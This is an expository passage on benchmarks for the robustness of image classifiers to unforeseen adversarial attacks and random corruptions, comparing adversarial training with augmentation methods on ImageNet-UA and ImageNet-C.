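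L2 training had the highest mUAR, 50.7, and the study recommends it as the baseline to beat. But L2 and L∞ training are about equally good for a defender who can give up only two or three points of clean accuracy. At 83.9% clean accuracy, L∞ training scores 42.3, and linear interpolation between the two nearest L2 networks also gives 42.3. At 86.2%, the scores are 30.7 for L∞ and 30.6 for L2. L2 training moves ahead only when training is strong enough to lower clean accuracy by several points. At 79.8%, it would score about 48.6, against 42.2 for L∞.

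The best network trained on none of the test attacks had an average UAR of 50.7, well below the scores of two networks tested on the attacks they were trained on. One trained on elastic warping with ε = 8 had a UAR of 91 against Elastic, and one trained on L1 changes with a limit of 306,000 had 87 against L1.

The average may also overstate how well Lp training works, because L1 is itself an Lp attack and JPEG is closely related. In the 2019 text, Kang and colleagues found that scores against the different Lp attacks were highly correlated, whereas scores against Elastic and Fog correlated little with these or with each other. If the best L2 network scored 90 against both L1 and JPEG, for example, its average over Elastic, Fog, Snow and Gabor would be 31.

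The 2019 text also reports that, on the 100-class version of ImageNet-C, training against small adversarial distortions generally raised average accuracy on random corruptions, while training against large ones often lowered it, mostly because clean accuracy fell. As Kang and colleagues trained harder against the JPEG attack, their networks withstood it better but classified images with ordinary JPEG compression less accurately, though still more accurately than the undefended network. Ordinary compression is a mild distortion, so the extra robustness couldn't make up for the lost clean accuracy.

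### Training against two attacks at once

Training on more than one attack might protect a model against more distortions. Kang and colleagues tried this by attacking each training picture in two ways and updating the weights on whichever copy gave the higher loss. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) had described this "max" loss in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

Training jointly on L∞ and L2 raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. It helped slightly against L1 and did no harm elsewhere, but a gain of 0.2 points is too small to justify computing two attacks at every step. The small gain isn't surprising, since scores against different Lp attacks are closely correlated, which suggests that L∞ and L2 training teach the network much the same thing.

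Pairing L∞ with a less similar attack did worse. Networks that Kang and colleagues trained on L∞ and L1 together were weaker against both attacks than networks trained on L1 alone, at all three strengths they tried. At the greatest strength, joint training scored 44 against L∞ and 62 against L1, while L1 training alone scored 59 and 87.

Training on L∞ and Elastic together worked better at low strength than at high strength. With L∞ at 4 and Elastic at 2, the jointly trained network scored 68 against L∞ and 63 against Elastic, close to the 72 and 68 of networks trained on each attack alone at the same strengths. With L∞ at 16 and Elastic at 8, it scored 69 and 43, compared with 89 and 91 for the networks trained on a single attack.

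Kang and colleagues blamed overfitting, where a network does well on its training pictures but badly on new ones. A network trained on both L∞ at 8 and Elastic at 4 had about 90% accuracy under each attack on training pictures. On new pictures it had 35% under L∞ and 74% under Elastic, and a second run from a different random start had 47% and 44%. L∞ training alone gave 81% on training pictures and 74% on new ones. During joint training, accuracy under Elastic fell on new pictures while training accuracy kept rising. A larger network, ResNet-101, helped slightly but still overfitted.

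Overfitting explains the gap between training and new pictures, but it doesn't explain why joint training scored so high on the training pictures. With L∞ at 16, networks trained jointly with L1 reached 86% to 88% on those pictures under the L∞ attack, compared with 68% for networks trained on L∞ alone. The joint loss can never be lower than the L∞ loss for the same weights, so adding an attack should have made the training task harder. Something else in the training must have differed, and the failures at high strength may reflect the training procedure as much as any conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

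In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Dai and colleagues later tried to improve transfer without a second attack by penalising how much the network's internal features can vary within the limit used for training. The penalty improved robustness to unseen attacks, but Dai and colleagues noted in 2024 that a stronger penalty also lowers clean accuracy.

### Augmentation on the same test

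The 2020 text reports scores for AugMix and two other augmentation methods against the same six attacks. Stylized ImageNet repaints the training photographs in the style of paintings, changing their texture but keeping their shapes. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to a square region of each picture. The table compares networks trained with these methods to the most relevant adversarially trained networks.

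| Training | Classes used in training | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 13.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 1,000 | 14.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 1,000 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 1,000 | 23.2 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 14.0 |
| Adversarial, L2, ε = 150 | 100 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 1 | 100 | 30.7 |
| Adversarial, L2, ε = 2,400 | 100 | 50.7 |

AugMix gained 10 points over ordinary training without computing any attacks, and Kang and colleagues suggested that methods other than adversarial training deserved more study. Stylized ImageNet and Patch Gaussian gained 1.4 and 3 points. All of these networks are still inaccurate under attack. Training on the test attack itself gives an average accuracy of about 66% across the 36 combinations of attack and size, so AugMix's score of 23.2 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 15%, and the best L2 network's 50.7 to roughly 34%.

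Comparing AugMix with the strongest L2 network is unfair in one respect, because that network lost 9.9 points of clean accuracy and AugMix lost little or none. The network trained with the smallest L2 limit is a better match. Its clean accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training, a difference of about five pictures out of 5,000. Its mUAR was 27.1, higher than AugMix's. Training with the smallest L∞ limit lowered clean accuracy by half a point and gave an mUAR of 30.7. So adversarial training did better on held-out attacks even when it barely reduced clean accuracy, although it still needed far more computation.

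### Why the two groups are not like for like

The augmented networks were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. To test them on ImageNet-100, Kang and colleagues masked the 900 outputs for the other classes, so each network had to choose among the remaining 100. These networks had about 94% to 95% clean accuracy, compared with about 87% for the network trained from scratch on 100 classes.

The extra accuracy can raise the UAR directly, since the normalising accuracies come from the 100-class networks. At the smallest fog size, the normalising accuracy is 85.8%, so a network that starts at 94% and loses little accuracy in thin fog would exceed it without any defence. The 1,000-class networks were also trained on about ten times as many photographs.

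These advantages did not help the undefended network. With ordinary training, the 1,000-class network scored 13.2 and the 100-class network scored 14.0. Higher clean accuracy helps little when an attack reduces accuracy to almost nothing at most sizes. It could matter more for AugMix, whose networks keep some accuracy under attack, but the size of this effect is unknown because the study has no AugMix network trained on 100 classes.

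Measuring each defence from its own baseline helps to allow for the mismatch. AugMix gained 10.0 points, and L2 training with the smallest limit gained 13.1. Adversarial training's 3-point lead is weak evidence that it works better, because the training sets differ. The strongest L2 network's 27.5-point lead is far too large for the number of classes to explain, though part of it comes from the similarity between L2 training and the L1 and JPEG tests.

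The adversarial scores may also be too high. When Kang and colleagues repeated part of the grid with new random seeds, and again with 50 attack steps instead of 200, the results barely changed. But they pointed to an L∞-trained network from other work that had seemed robust to L2 attacks but was much less robust when the attacks ran for a million steps. Ecosyste.ms' *ddkang/advex-uar issues and pull requests*, a listing of user reports about the study's code, includes an unresolved complaint that the released networks are less robust than the paper claims.

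The 2023 version removed the mismatch in classes by testing on all of ImageNet.

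## The 2023 comparison, on all of ImageNet with eight held-out attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues' 2023 version keeps the name ImageNet-UA and the rule that defenders may not train on the test attacks, but changes most of the rest. Every network now chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. An attack now succeeds if it causes any wrong label, whereas in 2019 it had to cause a specific one picked at random, and this change lowers accuracies. Of the six earlier test attacks, JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor remain, L1 is gone, and Fog has moved to a reserve list. Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel are new.

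### How an attack optimises its hidden variables

Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that draws a distortion on the picture x, and PGD adjusts its hidden settings δ. The Wood attack is the easiest to follow. It overlays rings like those in a sawn tree trunk. A point with coordinates u and v gets the ring value sin(√(u² + v²)), which depends only on the distance from the centre and so forms concentric waves. The hidden variables are inputs to this function. At medium strength, the attack does the following:

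1. It starts each value of δ at random, within a limit of 0.05 in either direction.
2. It draws the rings, overlays them on the picture and runs the network to get the loss.
3. It works backwards through the network, the overlay and the sine function to find the direction in which each value of δ would raise the loss.
4. It moves each value by 0.005 in that direction and cuts back any value that has passed 0.05.
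5. It repeats this until it has taken 80 steps.

Suppose δ shifts the coordinates. A point at u = 6, v = 2 is 6.32 from the centre, where the wave has the value 0.04. Shifting both coordinates by 0.05 raises this to 0.10, and shifting both by −0.05 lowers it to −0.02. At the crest of a wave, where the sine curve is flat, the same shifts change the value by less than 0.003. The attack therefore changes the picture mostly at the edges of the rings. The limit on δ controls how far the rings can bend, but the rings cover the picture whatever δ is.

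The JPEG attack, which matters most for the ranking, applies the same procedure to different variables. As Kang and colleagues described it in 2019, the attack splits the image into small patches and converts each one into frequency values, which record how much of each coarse or fine wave pattern the patch contains. PGD changes these values, by up to 3/255 each at medium strength, and the attack then rounds them, as the JPEG format does, and converts them back to pixels. Rounding has no useful derivative, so the attack uses a differentiable substitute. Each frequency value describes a whole patch, so changing one affects all the patch's pixels.

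The table lists the eight core attacks with their limits on δ at low, medium and high strength.

| Attack | What it does to the picture | Norm | Limits on δ | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | changes the frequency values of small patches | L∞ | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 80 |
| Elastic | warps it smoothly | L2 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 100 |
| Wood | overlays concentric rings | L∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 80 |
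| Glitch | greys it, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar | L∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 90 |
| Kaleidoscope | overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and edges | L∞ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 90 |
| Pixel | lowers the resolution, by a different amount in each block | L2 | 3, 5, 10 | 100 |
| Snow | adds flakes and adjusts the intensity of each one | L2 | 10, 15, 25 | 100 |
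| Gabor | covers it with striped noise | L∞ | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 100 |

The limits can't be compared between attacks, because a unit of δ means something different in each. Kaufmann and colleagues chose these eight because they are varied and work on networks of all sizes. Of the eight, only Elastic already existed as an attack, and they adapted it.

Defenders may tune their methods on a reserve list of eleven more attacks. For example, Klotski slides blocks of the picture around, Prison draws grey bars and changes only the pixels inside them, and Texture whitens everything except the outlines of objects. Mix blends in a picture of a different class, with a separate ratio for each pixel. This is close to an optimised version of Mixup, so a network trained with Mixup would have had an advantage if Mix had been a core attack.

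### UA2 and the three strengths

UA2, short for unforeseen adversarial accuracy, is the plain average of the accuracies under the eight core attacks:

UA2 = ⅛ · [Acc(JPEG) + Acc(Elastic) + Acc(Wood) + Acc(Glitch) + Acc(Kaleidoscope) + Acc(Pixel) + Acc(Snow) + Acc(Gabor)]

Each attack strength has its own UA2, and the main figure uses medium strength. A UA2 of 13.9 means that a network labels 13.9% of pictures correctly, on average, across the eight attacks.

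The 2019 score, mUAR, divided each accuracy by the accuracy that training on that attack achieves, and it covered six sizes per attack, including some very mild ones. UA2 does neither, so it is easier to read, but it doesn't measure resistance to mild versions of an attack or adjust for some attacks being much harder to defend against than others. If every network scores close to zero under an attack, that attack lowers every UA2 without helping to distinguish the defences.

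The evaluation also takes a lot of computation. The eight attacks need 740 PGD steps per picture, or 37 million forward and backward passes for ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. That is about as many as in 29 epochs of ordinary training.

### Can people still recognise the pictures?

Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to label pictures from the 200 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-R uses, because an attack that makes a picture unrecognisable would reveal little about a network's weaknesses. The raters chose from a list of labels, one of which was correct, or marked the picture as too corrupted. Four people rated each picture, and the majority answer was used.

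The raters labelled 95.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. For attacked pictures, the published average is 91.2%, although the eight listed rates average 90.8%. Under seven of the attacks, the raters labelled between 90.0% and 93.4% of pictures correctly. Under Glitch, they labelled only 80.2% correctly and marked 16.0% as too corrupted, so a network's errors under Glitch are partly understandable. They marked 4.2% of the unaltered pictures as too corrupted, a higher share than under six of the eight attacks, so some of these marks probably reflect difficult photographs.

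People had an easier task than the networks because they chose from a list that contained the right answer. But this advantage is far too small to explain the difference between about 91% for people and 13.9% for the best ResNet-50 in the main comparison.

### What each defence achieves on a ResNet-50

The table gives the medium-strength scores for ResNet-50 networks. Kaufmann and colleagues do not list clean accuracy beside the scores for DeepAugment, AugMix and Mixup. The L2 limits are on the 0-to-1 scale.

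| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepAugment | not given | 3.0 |
| AugMix | not given | 3.5 |
| Mixup | not given | 4.8 |
| MoEx | 79.1 | 6.0 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 6.1 |
| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 2/255 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, L2, ε = 1 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial, L2, ε = 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
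| Adversarial, L2, ε = 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |

Every augmentation method beat ordinary training, but none came near the strongest adversarial training. The methods that mix labels (Mixup, MoEx and CutMix) scored higher than AugMix and DeepAugment, which keep the original label. The order was the opposite in the PixMix experiments, where AugMix reduced errors under an L∞ attack and CutMix and Mixup slightly increased them. Although CutMix improved accuracy under the held-out attacks, it barely helped against L∞ attacks here either. Under 50-step PGD with a limit of 4/255, its accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training and 38.9% for the network trained with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

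Kaufmann and colleagues tested PixMix on CIFAR-10, alone and combined with adversarial training, but their tables contain no PixMix score for ImageNet.

AugMix looks weaker in the 2023 comparison than it did in 2019. In 2019 it gained 10.0 points of mUAR over ordinary training, more than a quarter of the 36.7 points that the best L2 network gained over its own baseline. In 2023 it gained 1.9 points of UA2, compared with 12.3 for L2 training. One likely reason is that partial resistance to mild distortions counted towards mUAR.

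### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy far more with 1,000 classes than with 100. With an L∞ limit of 2/255, the drop was 1.2 points in the 2019 experiment and 7.0 points here. CutMix raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points, so the network trained with a limit of 2/255 has 9.5 points less clean accuracy than the CutMix network. Its UA2 is only 0.3 points higher.

The strongest L2 network has a real advantage under attack, and whether that is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of all pictures comes from an attacker who picks one of the eight attacks at random, and the rest are unaltered. The overall accuracy is then

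(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · UA2

If attackers supply a fraction q of the pictures, overall accuracy in percent is 78.6 − 72.5q for CutMix and 56.1 − 42.2q for the L2 network. The L2 network is therefore more accurate than CutMix only when q is above 0.74, and more accurate than ordinary training only when q is above about 0.62. Someone building an ad blocker could reasonably give more weight to accuracy on attacked pictures, because errors on those matter more there.

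### The scores for each attack

Kaufmann and colleagues list the accuracy of four ResNet-50s under each attack. The table also includes the share of pictures that the human raters labelled correctly, and an average that leaves out JPEG. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Ordinary | CutMix | L∞, ε = 8/255 | L2, ε = 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 93.4 |
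| Elastic | 4.4 | 17.9 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 92.0 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 15.5 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 91.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 2.5 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 80.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 93.0 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 92.6 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 3.0 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 90.0 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 93.4 |
| Average of all eight | 1.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 90.8 |
| Average without JPEG | 1.8 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 90.4 |

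CutMix is more accurate than both adversarially trained networks under the Elastic attack, mostly because its clean accuracy is higher. CutMix keeps 23% of its clean accuracy, the L∞ network 22% and the L2 network 21%, while the ordinary network keeps 6%. All three defences protect about equally well against warping, but CutMix does so without losing accuracy on unaltered pictures.

On Snow and Glitch, the L2 and L∞ adversarially trained networks are both at least four times as accurate as CutMix, even though neither trained on anything that looks like snowflakes or shifted colours. Adversarial training also leads on Wood, by a smaller margin. On Pixel, CutMix's accuracy is between those of the L2 and L∞ networks.

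No defence works against Kaleidoscope or Gabor, although people still label 93% of those pictures correctly. CutMix's accuracy is 0.1% under Kaleidoscope, which adds coloured polygons, even though CutMix also hides parts of the object. PixMix would have better tested whether training on overlays protects against optimised overlays.

An attacker who could choose among the attacks would use Kaleidoscope against all four networks, and the L2 network's accuracy would then be 0.3% instead of 13.9%.

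### JPEG accounts for the L2 network's lead

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it scores 13.9 to L∞ training's 10.0, a lead of 3.9 points. The whole lead comes from JPEG, where the L2 network is 32.8 points more accurate, which adds 4.1 points to its average. On the other seven attacks, the L∞ network averages slightly higher, 10.4 to 10.2. The L2 network does better on Elastic, Pixel and Gabor, and the L∞ network does better on Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Snow.

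JPEG is also the core attack closest to ordinary Lp-bounded changes, so robustness to it is weak evidence that robustness carries over to a different kind of distortion. Excluding JPEG shrinks L2 training's lead over CutMix from 7.8 points to 3.3. The remaining lead is modest for a network that loses 22.5 points of clean accuracy.

L∞ training isn't necessarily weak against JPEG. Two larger networks trained with an L∞ limit of 4/255 kept 39.0% and 52.6% accuracy under the same attack, roughly matching or beating the L2 ResNet-50. The low score of 6.9 may be due to the small network, the larger training limit or the way this particular network was trained. JPEG scores from several ResNet-50s for each norm would make the case for L2 over L∞ much stronger.

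### Training within a perceptual limit

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2020. PAT limits how different two pictures would look to a person, rather than setting an Lp limit on pixels. It estimates this difference by comparing the hidden states that the pictures produce in an image classifier. The adversary can therefore make any kind of change that scores as small on this measure.

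Kaufmann and colleagues ran this comparison on 100 ImageNet classes to save computation. They also combined PAT with variation regularisation, which penalises how much internal features can vary. Dai and colleagues proposed this penalty in 2022. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Training, 100 classes | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
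| Adversarial, L2, ε = 4,800/255 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

PAT beats the L2 network by 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of UA2. Adding the penalty raises UA2 by another 3.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points. These scores are higher than those on 1,000 classes mainly because an attacker has fewer wrong answers to reach, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

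The size of PAT's advantage is uncertain because the main text reports a UA2 of 22.6 for the best Lp-trained network, while the appendix table reports 25.0. PAT's lead is three times as large with the lower figure as with the higher one.

### Numbers that do not agree

Several other figures in the 2023 text conflict, and some of them affect the comparison between augmentation and adversarial training.

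The ordinary ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6 in the main table and 1.0 in the table of augmentation methods. Chance in the attacks cannot explain the difference, because when Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for this network and 0.04 for the L2 network. The gap is small, but it matters for weak defences. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix together scored 1.8, which is nearly double the lower baseline but only 0.2 points above the higher one. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote that augmentation helps even where it lowers clean accuracy, and this network, with a clean accuracy of 75.8%, is the only example in the augmentation table.

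The combined network also scores lower than DeepAugment alone (3.0) or AugMix alone (3.5). The two methods could interfere with each other, but the combined and individual scores appear in different tables with different baselines, so a difference in evaluation could just as plausibly explain the gap. The combined score is therefore poor evidence about whether the gains from augmentation methods add together.

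The mildest L2 network and the mildest L∞ network both have 69.1% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 6.4. Their training limits are different, so a copying error is more likely than a coincidence. If so, at least one of the two rows is wrong, and it is unclear how L2 and L∞ training compare when clean accuracy is still fairly high. The rows for the stronger limits don't have this problem.

The printed formula for the attacks contains an error. It has PGD minimise the loss on the true label, which would help the network. The formula is probably left over from the 2019 version, in which the attacks minimised the loss on a chosen wrong label. Accuracy falls steeply as the attacks take more steps, so the attacks themselves clearly work in the intended direction.

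### How far to trust the attacks

A high score is less reliable than a low one, because a better attack might have fooled the network on more pictures. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their gradient-based search with a random search that tried 1,000 settings per picture. UA2 was 74.1 under the random search and 7.2 under the gradient-based search. Random search is therefore much too weak to show whether a network has masked its gradients.

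The 2023 comparison also included stronger attacks on a few networks, using two components of AutoAttack with L∞ limits. For the ResNet-50 trained with an L∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 38.9% to 33.8%, so most of its measured robustness was real. For DINOv2, a large pretrained network with no adversarial training, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%.

The DINOv2 result is a reason for caution about CutMix and MoEx, which also had no adversarial training and whose robustness to held-out attacks was tested with PGD. Some of their 6 points could reflect PGD's failure to find the worst-case distortions. AutoAttack cannot check this, so a check would need longer runs, several restarts or a new attack.

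The scores assume that the attacker has the network's weights. Attackers without them can compute the distortion on another network and hope it transfers. In an experiment on 1,000 pictures, attacks computed on three other networks left an ordinary ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 37.0% to 43.2% over the eight distortions, compared with 13.2% when the attacker used the ResNet-50 itself. The main table gives 1.6% rather than 13.2%, so the attack settings must have been weaker in this experiment, and only the comparison within it is useful. Kaleidoscope was again the exception, leaving the ResNet-50 with at most 5.8% accuracy even when the attacker had optimised it on another network.

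### Later work with the same attacks

In 2024, Dai and colleagues wrote that few works had studied robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that long evaluation times were holding back tests of new defences. Some apparent follow-ups are not new evidence. For example, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023), listed by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, is the same study under another title. Computing a UA2 requires the newer repository, *adversarial-corruptions*, because Kang and colleagues' *advex-uar* covers only the 2019 test.

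*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to an independent test on ImageNet. They started with a standard ResNet-50, planted eight hidden triggers in it for another part of the study, and fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet pictures for one epoch. One group of networks received adversarial training with Lp-bounded changes to the picture, and another received latent adversarial training, which applies the worst-case change to the activations of a hidden layer. A control group received random changes to that layer. They then tested the networks on 18 of the attacks from ImageNet-UA.

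Ordinary adversarial training left the network less robust to these attacks at most checkpoints from most runs. This seems to contradict the 2023 scores, where adversarial training raised UA2 from 1.6 to as much as 13.9, but Casper and colleagues see no conflict because some of their runs did improve robustness. The training also lasted only one epoch, which may be enough to damage what a network has learned about ordinary pictures but not enough to build much robustness. The experiment is therefore evidence against brief adversarial fine-tuning, and weaker evidence about networks that receive adversarial training throughout.

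Casper and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by the area under the curve of the best compromises. Latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its benefit may have carried over better to the held-out attacks because changes to hidden activations do not have to correspond to small changes in pixels.

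Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, used the eight core attacks at medium strength on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They dropped the assumption that the defender never learns about new attacks. Instead, the defender trains against a known attack, deploys the network and fine-tunes it whenever somebody discovers another one. Their method adds a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's output scores from those for the clean picture:

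R = the average over x of [ the maximum over allowed x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ]

Here h(x) is the list of scores the network gives the classes. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES but measures the distance between raw scores instead of probabilities. Dai and colleagues judge networks by union accuracy, which counts a picture as correct only if the network withstands every known attack on it. The L2 ResNet-50 of 2023 could have a union accuracy of at most 0.3% on the eight core attacks, because that was its accuracy under Kaleidoscope alone.

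## Random corruptions, where the ranking reverses

Adversarial training led the 2023 comparison because an attacker optimised every distortion. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the eight core distortions without an attacker, drawing the hidden settings δ at random. In this test, both adversarially trained networks did worse than a network with no defence.

The table compares the random and optimised versions for six ResNet-50s. It also gives their mCE on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

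| Training | Accuracy, random δ (%) | mCE | UA2, optimised δ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 65.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, L2, ε = 5 | 43.2 | 89.0 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 40.6 | 85.1 | 10.0 |

The two random tests rank the networks in almost the same order. DeepAugment does best on both, followed by the other augmented networks, the ordinary network, and the two adversarially trained networks. Optimising δ moves the adversarially trained networks to the top and drops DeepAugment from first to last among the three augmentation methods.

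Most of the reversal comes from clean accuracy, where the L2 network is 20 points behind the ordinary one. Random distortions lower the L2 network's accuracy by 13 points and the ordinary network's by 21, so the L2 network loses less but remains less accurate. Optimised distortions remove nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy, so its 20-point lead on clean images no longer matters.

The eight distortions differ greatly in how much their damage depends on optimisation by an attacker. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 75.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 74.8% under random Snow, 74.3% under random JPEG and 74.1% under random Pixel. In the main comparison, the optimised versions of these three reduced its accuracy to 0.3% or less. Random Kaleidoscope reduced accuracy to 6.3%, so its polygons do most of their damage without optimisation.

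### How ImageNet-C and mCE work

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which produced 3.75 million test images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression).

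Some corruptions are much harder than others, which is why mCE measures errors relative to AlexNet's. For a corruption c, with E(c, s) as the network's error rate at severity s and E_A(c, s) as AlexNet's:

CE(c) = 100 × [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [E_A(c, 1) + … + E_A(c, 5)]

mCE is the plain average of the 15 CE values. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, measured an ordinary ResNet-50 at 45.8% accuracy on fog and AlexNet at 18.1%. The error rates are 54.2% and 81.9%, which gives a CE of 66. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 5.8% accuracy on the same pictures, for a CE of 115. A score above 100 means that the network does worse than AlexNet.

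A variant, relative mCE, counts only the errors a corruption adds to the errors made on clean images. It is meant to separate robustness from clean accuracy, but a network that gave every image the same label would get a perfect score of 0. CIFAR-10-C has no standard AlexNet baseline, so researchers usually report plain average accuracy there.

The file format also affects the scores, because the published ImageNet-C pictures are JPEG files and the compression adds faint artefacts on top of the corruption. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained on Gaussian noise against the strongest Gaussian noise in the set. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory and 10% accurate on the published files, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. Scores from the two versions are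 not comparable.

Published results for adversarially trained networks also differ. The PixMix paper reported an mCE of 92.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with an L∞ limit of 8/255, while Kaufmann and colleagues reported 85.1 for one with the same limit and clean accuracy. The PixMix paper also ranked its L2 network ahead of its L∞ network, the reverse of the order in 2023, though its L2 network had a higher clean accuracy. It is unclear which norm does more harm on ImageNet-C, but all of these networks scored worse than ordinarily trained ones.

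### Why optimisation changes the order

Ford and colleagues use geometry to explain the gap between random and worst-case errors. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The network mislabels the pictures in some region near that point. The chance that random noise moves the picture into this region is proportional to the region's size, whereas an attacker only needs to find its nearest point.

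Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves a picture by a distance close to σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions. If the boundary of the error region is flat, the distance d to the nearest error follows from the error rate μ under that noise:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is therefore at a distance of 0.23. The noise moves the picture by about 5.5, or 24 times as far. Although the network classifies 99% of the noisy pictures correctly, an attacker can still fool it with a change far smaller than the noise.

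Halving the error rate to 0.5% would increase the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.26. Doubling the distance to 0.47 would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Augmentation can therefore raise accuracy on random distortions by several percentage points without making attacks much harder.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the relation between these two measurements was close to the formula's prediction. Training on Gaussian noise mainly raised the noise level the network could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the nearest error, so each method most improved the quantity closest to its training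 objective.

They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the error rate under the noise is μ, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. On ImageNet with heavy noise of σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the median distance to the nearest error could exceed 5, the strongest L2 limit in the 2023 comparison. The theorem does not directly cover snow or polygons, but the difference between hitting a region at random and searching for its nearest point applies to them too.

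The same link can help the defender, because under the flat-boundary formula, doubling d also doubles the noise level at which the network has a 1% error rate. A small gain in worst-case distance therefore brings a much larger gain in tolerance to random noise, so adversarial training should help against at least some random corruptions.

### Which corruptions adversarial training helps with

Studies disagreed about whether adversarial training improves accuracy on random corruptions. Ford and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet that Mądry and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for ordinary training. Rusak and colleagues tested two released ImageNet networks with L∞ adversarial training and found that accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for the ResNet-50 of Shafahi and colleagues, and from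 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152 with an added denoising layer.

The results look less contradictory when broken down by corruption. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 13 corruptions that both studies tested. The ImageNet-C columns are for the ResNet-50.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, adversarial | ImageNet-C, ordinary | ImageNet-C, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
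| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 23.8 | 12.4 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | 38.7 | 21.4 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 38.7 | 30.4 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | 36.2 | 31.4 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | 32.5 | 24.4 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 45.8 | 5.8 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 68.0 | 51.1 |
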